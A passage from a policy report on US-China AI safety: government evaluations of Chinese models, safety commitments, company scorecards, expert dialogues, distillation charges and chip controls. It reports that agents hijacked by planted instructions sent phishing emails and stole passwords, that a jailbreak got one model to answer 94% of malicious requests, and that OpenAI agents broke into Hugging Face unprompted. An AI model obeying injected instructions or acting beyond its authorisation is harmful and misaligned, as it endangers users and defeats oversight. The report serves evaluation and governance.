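
The largest differences were in security. In one set of tests, run in a simulation, agents came across malicious instructions while working on a user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents on American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails or stole passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the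 American models.

CAISI has published at least four more evaluations since then, the last of them with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

| Model and developer | Published | Capability | Safeguards and censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | September 2025 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | 94% of malicious requests answered after a jailbreak |
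| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Followed about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | May 2026 | About 8 months behind the American frontier | No results in the published summary |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of 10 exploit-writing tasks |
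| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average; the best American models reached 28.5 | Did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks |

To say that one model is eight months behind another, CAISI needs a single scale. CAISI (2026) borrows one from school examinations, treating the models as students and the tasks as questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

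p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of success. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of success on a given task. DeepSeek's score was close to that of GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

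DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight, because CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and kept some of them private so developers could not train for them. But CAISI gave its five subjects equal weight, and for two of them, cyber and abstract reasoning, the published scores for V4 Pro come from one benchmark each. V4 Pro did badly on both and nearly matched the American models in mathematics, so a different weighting would change the estimated gap. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows it holding fairly steady.

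CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the safeguards of the Chinese and American models under different conditions. Testers downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own servers, but they tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on, as the public would use them. Z.ai's own service may also add filters, and CAISI acknowledged that tests there could produce different results. The comparison is still a fair measure of the danger, since a criminal can also download GLM-5.2 and strip out its refusals. It is weaker evidence of how carefully Z.ai runs its own product.

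GLM-5.2 was safer than earlier Chinese models in some ways. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It answered fewer sensitive questions about biology than the other Chinese models, though many more than the American ones. CAISI graded those answers for willingness and detail but not for accuracy, so the scores do not show that GLM-5.2 would help someone make a virus.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. The conclusion is based on a simulated attack against a network with no active defenders, which the model completed in full in one of ten attempts. The two institutes published the assessment on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the company's deadline for letting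 anyone download it. There is no sign that Moonshot changed its plans because of the result.

### Whether the tests help cooperation

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the first evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's instructions also covered how widely people use foreign models and who is winning the international competition. CAISI reported on prices and downloads, and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. These findings might interest customers, but they have little to do with preventing accidents.

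The later evaluations are more even-handed. CAISI reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in the world when Z.ai released it. Before testing, CAISI reproduced some of the developers' results to check that it had set the models up properly. Chinese engineers could learn from these documents, including which kinds of attack still work.

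Beijing does not seem to have answered CAISI's figures in detail. Chinese specialists have objected mainly to the use of safety as an argument in economic competition. In May 2026, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI and open models as security threats, according to aisafetychina. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Chinese participants at a conference in Shanghai in July argued that American chip controls leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for safety testing. This is plausible for a small laboratory, but it doesn't explain why companies publish so few of the tests they do run.

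CAISI can download most Chinese models, but Chinese testers cannot download the leading American ones, so Washington has little need to negotiate for access and Beijing would have to request it. Exchanging methods would still help CAISI, because it can observe what a Chinese model does but doesn't know what the developer tried before release or why the developer judged the model safe to release.

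So far these evaluations have mostly served competition. CAISI could also use them to cooperate by sending the Chinese developer its findings before publishing them, as security researchers often do with software flaws, and including the developer's reply.

### The promises made in Seoul and in China

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Nine were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and one was Chinese, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies. Four more companies joined later, two of them Chinese (MiniMax and 01.AI).

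In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium guided by the industry ministry, organised the commitments with CAICT. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, a ByteDance subsidiary, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, but not Moonshot.

The table compares the two texts, using AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). (AGORA is an online archive of AI laws and policies.)

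| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Say at what point a severe risk would be intolerable, and give examples | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| If a model crosses the line | In the extreme, do not develop or deploy it | Nothing specific |
| Testing | Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Have specialists attack the model before release or update |
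| Outside testers | Consider their results "as appropriate", and explain their role | Not mentioned |
| Publication | A safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025 | Safety measures, the model's abilities and limits, and potential risks |
| Open models | Not mentioned | "Appropriate safety measures" |

Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because some of the wording is identical. The main thing the Chinese text leaves out is the red line. In the virus example, a company that had signed in Seoul should decide in advance how much help from its model would be too much, and cancel the model if it could not reduce the danger. A company that signed only the Chinese text should test the model and manage the risk, but could release it whatever the result. Singer suggests that Beijing left out the red line because it did not want to seem to restrain an industry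 it was counting on for growth.

The Chinese promises may have more official weight. An AIIA pledge from around 2020 became a basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, according to Singer. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that 13 Chinese companies have since signed commitments on AI agent safety organised by the alliance. If the pattern holds, the commitments companies sign through the AIIA will shape rules they later have to follow.

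### Who published a framework

Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework by late 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American research group that tests frontier models. The twelve included nine of the eleven American signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all three Chinese signatories among the companies that had not published one.

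Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google also had theirs before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul promise does not explain all nine. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs, or a draft, in the last days before the February 2025 deadline, which is good evidence that the promise changed what some American companies did. Zhipu had the same deadline but did not publish a framework by then.

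Leading AI companies then began to weaken their commitments. Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. In February 2026, the third version of its policy reduced this to a promise to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors were doing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. These changes affect the most demanding clause of the Seoul commitments, which made no exception for competition.

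Some of those competitors are Chinese. If Anthropic would stop only when its rivals did, it would need to know what DeepSeek or Z.ai would do with an equally dangerous model, and neither company has explained this in a published framework. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to pause frontier development. Their condition was that developers in several countries, including China, stop together on terms that outsiders could verify, but no arrangement for verifying this exists.

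In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published the nearest Chinese equivalent to a company safety framework. Their risk management framework sets red lines for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. It does not bind any of the companies, but it shows that Chinese specialists can write such a document without waiting for their government.

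### What the scorecards say

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, grades AI companies about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six subjects, though not every expert graded every subject. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them.

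| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind (US-owned) | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | F | D- |

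The French company Mistral came last with 0.33. The Chinese companies did worst where the grade depends on published documents. On current harms, which includes tests of model behavior, Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI. The leaders also failed to meet some standards. For instance, none of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model helps people do something dangerous.

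Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek would probably have scored somewhat higher if the institute had measured only their actual safety practices. It relied mainly on public evidence, and admits that it often cannot distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. One indicator was whether the company had answered the institute's survey, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists Alibaba and DeepSeek among the four that didn't. Other indicators covered a reporting scheme run by the G7, to which China does not belong, and support for a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute had promoted. To limit the bias, the institute gave the graders an explanation of Chinese regulation, and one of the seven graders works in Beijing.

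Even so, these problems do not fully explain the failing grades for risk assessment, because Z.ai answered the survey and the graders still found almost nothing to assess.

A second count, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, covered only published test results. The firm reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found safety results for 31 of them (3.6 per cent), and only nine of the 31 had results published at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

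That percentage exaggerates the problem a little. Nine companies cannot have released 857 flagship models, so the count must include many small variants, and it goes back to years when few developers anywhere published such tests. There is no American figure to compare it with. The companies may also have run tests that they did not publish. The nine results at launch are harder to excuse, because that is when customers and regulators need the information. Z.ai, which has signed both sets of commitments, reported no results of its own on safeguards for GLM-5.2, its best model at the time.

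Concordia AI tests the models directly, which avoids rewarding companies for good paperwork. Its monitoring platform measures dangerous abilities and safeguards in models from the US, China and elsewhere, and combines the two into a risk score. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that in the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. But the platform relies largely on public tests, for which developers can train their models, and a trend across many models does not show that any particular Chinese company kept its promise.

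### What might have moved Chinese companies

Chinese companies' safety practices have improved somewhat. GLM-5.2 resists attacks that worked on DeepSeek's models a year earlier, and more companies have signed safety commitments. However, the Future of Life Institute's grades do not show general progress. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported promising signs among some of the weaker companies in December 2025. By the following July, Z.ai had fallen from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F, while Alibaba stayed at D-. The institute had added two indicators and a new grader since December, so the lower grades may not mean the companies became less careful.

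Domestic rules best explain Chinese companies' safety commitments. Asia Society reported from Shanghai that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and that their regulators are mainly concerned with political content. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered with the government. China Media Project notes that the AI safety standards Beijing issued in March 2025 had been in preparation since at least February 2024. The companies that signed the AIIA commitments in December 2024 therefore knew the standards were coming, and some of what they promised would soon be expected of them anyway.

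The test results fit this explanation. Kimi K2 Thinking was far more likely to follow the party line in Chinese than in English, while GLM-5.2 answered biology questions that American models refused. A company mainly trying to satisfy a Chinese regulator would probably produce models like these. Differences in training data could also explain some of the results.

Customer demand could explain the better resistance to hijacking. A business will not give an agent access to its email account if a stranger can take control of the agent with a single message, so Z.ai had a commercial reason to fix this regardless of any commitments it had signed. But few customers would pay extra for a model that refuses questions about viruses. Outside reviewers have also had some effect. DeepSeek added details about safety to its paper on the R1 model in response to referees before *Nature* published it in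 September 2025.

The case for the shared commitments is weaker. The Seoul text evidently influenced what Chinese companies promised, but the three that signed it did not publish the frameworks it required. Z.ai was the first of the three to sign, and its GLM-5.2 model refused more biology questions than other Chinese models did. That could be an effect of the commitments, but one test of one company's model is weak evidence.

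SemiAnalysis's data could help separate these causes. Seven of the nine companies it covers, or their subsidiaries, signed the AIIA commitments, while Moonshot and StepFun did not. If the seven began to publish more safety results after December 2024 and the other two did not, the commitments probably had some effect. If all nine improved after a new Chinese rule took effect, the rule would be the better explanation. An improvement only in models for foreign customers would point to commercial pressure or foreign law. The strongest evidence would be a Chinese company withholding a profitable model, without a regulator's order, because the model had crossed a danger threshold. No Chinese company appears to have announced such a decision.

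## Unofficial dialogues between experts

American and Chinese officials held no formal talks on AI for more than two years after the Geneva meeting of May 2024, but experts from the two countries kept meeting. Concordia AI counts twelve unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to Kimmel. Some attract little attention. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that a group of experts with close government ties met in Thailand at about the same time as the Geneva talks. Another group, on the digital economy, held its eighth meeting in Beijing in October 2025. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) contains that meeting's recommendations on chips, AI and mobile networks.

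The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have published enough to be assessed in some detail. Participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue claim to have influenced a presidential statement, but there is little public evidence for this.

### What experts can do that officials cannot

Experts can suggest something without committing their governments to it. Suppose an American professor proposes that both countries explain how they keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. If the Chinese scholars dislike the idea, neither government has made or refused an offer. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, calls this "total deniability" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He adds that officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a 50-page study.

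Participants can bring an idea to a government by meeting or briefing officials, publishing a paper or taking a government job. On the second day of a conference in Beijing in March 2024, IDAIS scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. An official who likes an idea must then persuade colleagues and put it to the other government. The experts have little say by that stage. Edelman compares the process to UN expert groups on cybersecurity, whose conclusions governments can adopt in part or ignore.

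Deniability also makes the dialogues' influence on policy hard to prove. Governments have little reason to disclose where they got an idea, and the experts' own claims are hard to rely on because they benefit from taking credit.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) grew out of a forum at Tsinghua in July 2019. Brookings staff approached Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who founded CISS, and the two teams first met that October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, says in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that he worried the two countries would misread each other's intentions and enter a military AI arms race. The Minderoo Foundation of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, has helped pay for the meetings.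 The teams meet in third countries, though they met online during the pandemic. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026.

For the first few years they published nothing. Meserole credits this privacy and the dinners between sessions with building trust. Each side also wrote memos before the early rounds, and he thinks the most useful were about how AI systems fail. If the Americans believe the Chinese don't understand the dangers, they may conclude that China will rush ahead and that the US must do the same. The memos weakened that argument, at least for the people who read them.

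The teams soon found that they used the same words differently, so they began a glossary. The Chinese team proposed 64 terms and the American team 42, and by early 2024 they had reached joint interpretations of 25, according to CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). For the first six terms, which included "autonomous weapons systems", they compared the definitions their governments already used without trying to merge them. This was sensible, because two governments could agree to restrict "autonomous weapons" and later find that they had meant different weapons. China, for example, once proposed a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that excluded any weapon a person can switch off.

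Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, designed many of the dialogue's scenario exercises. They began as short hypotheticals about accidents with AI-enabled weapons, disinformation and nuclear use. Schneider avoided showing which country had caused the accident, so nobody had to defend their own side. Later war games put Americans and Chinese on the same team. The two delegations took turns writing the scenarios, and Schneider learned from their choice of subjects, since each side tended to propose what it feared most.

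Recent rounds have moved towards frontier AI. In Munich in February 2025, the teams discussed more than 20 terms for AI risks, and Michael Sellitto of Anthropic chaired a session on how to grade them, according to CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025). In Dubai that November, they worked on risk tiers and the meaning of "loss of control", and ran exercises on non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). Yuyuan Tantian put nearly the same questions first on its list for the official dialogue eleven months later.

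The experts still disagree about artificial general intelligence. In January 2025 Lu Chuanying, a member of the Chinese team, doubted that current methods would lead to it, while Xiao Qian of CISS described a fierce debate among Chinese scientists. This somewhat supports Sullivan's view that the Chinese doubts he heard about in Geneva were sincere, though Lu was speaking only for himself.

In June 2026 CISS published a collection of five essays by Xiao and colleagues that draw on the dialogue. CISS researchers wrote them, so they do not show what the Americans would accept. In one of the more practical proposals, Sun Chenghao suggests that the two countries break nuclear operations down into steps and look for the AI risks in each. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. He would also extend the principle of human control to other strategic weapons, and let unofficial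 talks work out which ones.

### Red lines and ways to check them

IDAIS brings together senior scientists, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It is broader than a US-China dialogue, since Hinton and Bengio, for example, work in Canada. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists four meetings: near Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025. After the first meeting, the scientists asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, as quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024).

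In Beijing they proposed five red lines, set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help
- act to gain undue power or influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
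- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

Words such as "undue" and "substantially" leave a lot of room for argument. Models have probably crossed the fourth line already, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without instructions from a person. Whether that break-in crossed the line depends on how serious the losses were.

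The scientists also described how to enforce the lines. Governments would register the largest training runs, and developers would have to show that a model could not cross a line. International auditors would then check each country's rules, and countries that failed would lose access to global markets. This last step seems out of reach for now, because the US and China would have to let outsiders judge their laws, and the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI even without penalties.

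Six months later in Venice, the scientists concentrated on procedures. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for national authorities to agree on incident reports and emergency plans. It also called for developers of the most capable models to produce a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe, which independent auditors could examine. For example, a laboratory worried about biological misuse would have to report that its model failed a virus test and also explain why the test was hard enough and why its safeguards would hold. This stricter requirement would apply once a model crossed an early-warning threshold, before it reached a red line.

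The most useful proposal from these dialogues for two distrustful governments was research on verification. The Chinese government might want to know whether a laboratory in San Francisco really ran an agreed test on the model it released, but the laboratory won't hand over the model's parameters. A secure verification method would confirm that the laboratory ran the test without revealing the parameters, perhaps through an outside auditor, tamper-proof software records or special features on the chips. Such methods could ease the dispute between Chinese researchers, who say nobody can assess a model without access to it, and Americans, who fear giving technology away. Most of these methods are still at an early stage.

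The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 is a research agenda from a separate meeting hosted by Singapore's government. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including researchers from Tsinghua, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. They also argued that competitors can share some of this work out of self-interest, as rival aircraft makers share safety information. The document does not commit anyone to fund or carry out the research.

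### Which subjects suit rivals

Researchers tried to identify promising subjects more systematically in two 2025 papers. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects on which the two countries already think alike. They collected 44 government and company documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They marked 430 relevant passages and sorted them by the risk or remedy discussed. Two of the researchers then separately judged how closely the countries agreed on each subject, and discussed the cases where their judgments differed until they settled them.

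| Overlap | Risks | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Bias; systems that fail in unusual conditions; unexplained decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing, including adversarial testing; outside audits; registration; watermarks |
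| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; limits on data or computing power; pilot projects |

Agreement was strongest on fairly bland subjects. On dangerous capabilities, Chinese evaluators at CAICT classed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Americans were more likely to ask how much more a model would help someone make a weapon than an internet search would. Siddiqui and colleagues still recommend that the two governments discuss dangerous capabilities and leave ordinary product reliability to standards bodies. They acknowledge that agreement on a subject does not make it the most valuable one to discuss.

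The results are also somewhat out of date. Many of the American passages came from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has revoked. On the Chinese side, TC260 removed a mention of chemical and biological weapons from a draft standard in 2024, but its later frameworks cover both these weapons and loss of control. A new count would probably show more agreement on dangerous capabilities and less on bias.

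*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks of such cooperation. A joint project to test whether AI can attack power grids, for example, could involve all four. It might teach both sides to build more dangerous models, or help the weaker side catch up. To make the test realistic, the Americans might have to reveal flaws in their own grid. A dishonest partner could also hide a back door in the shared software.

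Bucknall and colleagues judged it easier to cooperate on verification research and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure or joint evaluations. Verification often means confirming a claim that a developer has already made, such as how much computing power it used, so it need not uncover anything new. Protocols mostly record what both sides know. There are exceptions, such as verification through chips, which may require engineers to know a lot about the other country's hardware. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find hidden flaws.

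The Cold War offers an encouraging precedent. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without giving away how the weapons worked.

The two papers appear to disagree about evaluations because the word means something different in each. American and Chinese officials can discuss which dangers to test for, and how, without running a test together. The exchange of testing practices Bessent has proposed for the SI Dialogue is closer to writing a protocol than to running a joint test, so by the reasoning of Bucknall and colleagues it is one of the easier places to start.

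### Did the governments take up these ideas?

The strongest claims of influence concern human control of nuclear weapons and the incident channel. The dates of earlier proposals offer a partial test.

| Date | Who | Proposal or decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US government | Keep a human in the loop for all steps critical to a nuclear decision |
| 5 April 2024 | Brookings, on the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue | Humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons |
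| September 2024 | IDAIS | Incident reporting among national AI safety authorities |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| 12 May 2026 | Xiao Qian, quoted by aisafetychina | Communication mechanisms for AI incidents |
| 3 September 2026 | Xiao | Emergency contact points between agencies |
| 20–25 September 2026 | Both governments | Bessent proposes an incident channel; the two sides agree to set one up |

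The dialogue's wording on nuclear weapons is close to that of the Lima statement and appeared seven months earlier. Colin Kahl, who led the American team and had been the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, said in January 2025 that the presidents had endorsed a principle the experts had agreed on. Forrest went further and gave the glossary some of the credit. Both men know the dialogue well but may not be impartial, since Kahl led a delegation and Forrest paid for the meetings. No official account of the Lima statement seems to mention the dialogue.

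The dialogue cannot have given Washington the principle, because the US government had adopted a stricter version in 2022. It may have mattered more in Beijing, by showing Chinese officials early on what wording the Americans would accept. But the Chinese team's progress report, dated a day after the Brookings article, does not mention nuclear weapons among the points of agreement. Perhaps the Chinese side was not ready to announce such an agreement publicly, but the omission is at least a reason to doubt that Beijing had already settled on the principle.

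The case for expert influence on the incident channel is weaker. Xiao published her proposal for contact points only 17 days before Bessent made his, which left little time for it to affect him. Her suggestion in May and the one from Venice came early enough, but hotlines are an obvious idea, and Chinese leaders had reportedly shown interest in one for AI in 2023. The Hugging Face break-in also gave both governments a new reason to want a channel. The experts may still have made it easier for Beijing to agree within five days, because Chinese scholars had been recommending something similar for months.

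A comparison of the dialogues' proposals with later official texts should include the unsuccessful proposals too. A dozen dialogues can produce so many recommendations that a few would resemble official texts even if no official had read them. Fu writes in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* that the Brookings-Tsinghua teams also worked on a norm against using AI weapons on nuclear power plants and large dams, but the two governments have not announced any such agreement.

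### Objections to the dialogues

The same people take part in these dialogues repeatedly. Saad Siddiqui, who helped lead both 2025 papers, works at the Safe AI Forum, which convenes IDAIS. Bengio signed IDAIS statements, co-wrote one of the papers and helped plan the Singapore Consensus. Xue Lan of Tsinghua also worked on the Consensus and spoke at the Brookings-Tsinghua meeting in Munich. Such a small circle can mistake its own agreement for agreement between countries, and Kimmel found former official negotiators less hopeful than participants in unofficial talks. Regular participants reply, correctly, that trust depends on meeting the same people again, but that is also a reason to add some sceptics who will keep coming.

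China-US Focus criticizes the dialogues for drawing most participants from foreign policy and the military, with too few scientists and industry experts. The Chinese list for the 2024 Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue supports this. Of the 17 people it names, only one, the head of a human-computer interaction laboratory, has an obviously technical job. Anthropic's role in Munich was an improvement, but the published accounts of the Munich and Dubai rounds name nobody from a Chinese AI company. The criticism does not apply to IDAIS, where scientists do most of the talking.

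The same list includes two retired senior colonels, a scholar from a state think tank on international relations, and some "important team members" who preferred to stay anonymous. American critics may reasonably suspect that such participants repeat official positions or gather information. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that unofficial talks could reveal what a country's AI can do. But a Chinese scholar without official connections could not take ideas to anyone in power, and Kahl had his own ties to the Pentagon. Close ties to government probably make the talks less candid but more useful. Participants can limit the risk of revealing too much by working from public incidents. Kyle Chan suggested this approach for the first official exchanges in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

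Some researchers may also stay away because they fear that attending will make future travel harder or cause trouble for their employers. Xiao wants venues where they can disagree without that fear.

The most basic objection is that experts cannot commit anyone to anything. Edelman concedes this and says their job is to supply better ideas. Ryan Hass of Brookings adds that progress comes in jumps, after meetings that seem to achieve nothing. He may be right, but one could use that argument to justify almost any number of fruitless meetings. After 14 rounds, the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has produced a glossary and a group of people who know each other well. It plausibly also contributed to one sentence in a presidential statement, but this is unproven.

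The two governments could get more from these experts by giving them a specific task and a deadline. The SI Dialogue has yet to agree on what counts as a major AI risk, and the teams that met in Dubai have already held a round of talks on risk tiers. They could grade the same ten public incidents separately, compare the results and send officials a list of the cases on which they disagree. Neither government has publicly said that it has asked for such work.

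## What each government did while the talks went on

Twelve days before the first session of the new AI dialogue in September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI models. Over the next three months, the United States tightened its chip controls, China drafted controls on exports of its own AI, and American officials reportedly blamed China-linked hackers for breaking into government networks. Some of the same people were involved in both the talks and the rivalry.

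### The distillation charges

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to one AI model and trains a weaker one on the answers so that it responds similarly. Developers often do this with their own models to produce cheaper versions. The leading American companies forbid customers from using their models' answers to build a competitor, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China.

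The White House accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale in April 2026, a few weeks before Trump went to Beijing, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency repeated the accusation in a more detailed joint advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of what the companies were doing, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

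The agencies said that since 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. According to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), the companies are alleged to have sent requests through several routes to get unauthorized access and to have bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

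The agencies also claimed that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. The number of tokens does not establish this. A few billion tokens would be a tiny share of the nearly 15 trillion that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, but even a tiny share could matter a lot, because a model can learn much more per token from a stronger model's answers than from ordinary web pages.

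China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. It called the charges baseless and said that distillation is a neutral method that companies everywhere use. It said American companies extensively distil Chinese models too. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, but said China was still willing to hold the AI talks that the two presidents had agreed on. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) translates the statement in full.

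The ministry is right that distillation is common, but the agencies were complaining about how the companies got access. The ministry's only reply to that complaint was that the American terms of use were unfair. Its accusation of double standards is also rather weak, because most leading Chinese developers publish their models' parameters and invite others to build on them.

On the day of the advisory, Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Twelve days later, Bessent and He Lifeng held the first session as planned.

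### The chip rule before Shenzhen

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in other countries. A developer in Shanghai, for example, might use 1,000 of them in a Malaysian data centre over the internet.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule against this. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how much calculation the chips can do. VOA's *US moves to restrict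 China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates this to roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, so the developer in Shanghai would be well over the limit.

BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading one Chinese customer's work over several connected sites. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. BIS thinks smugglers could divert chips from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, so the rule also requires licences for shipments of such chips to those countries, with an exception for American companies.

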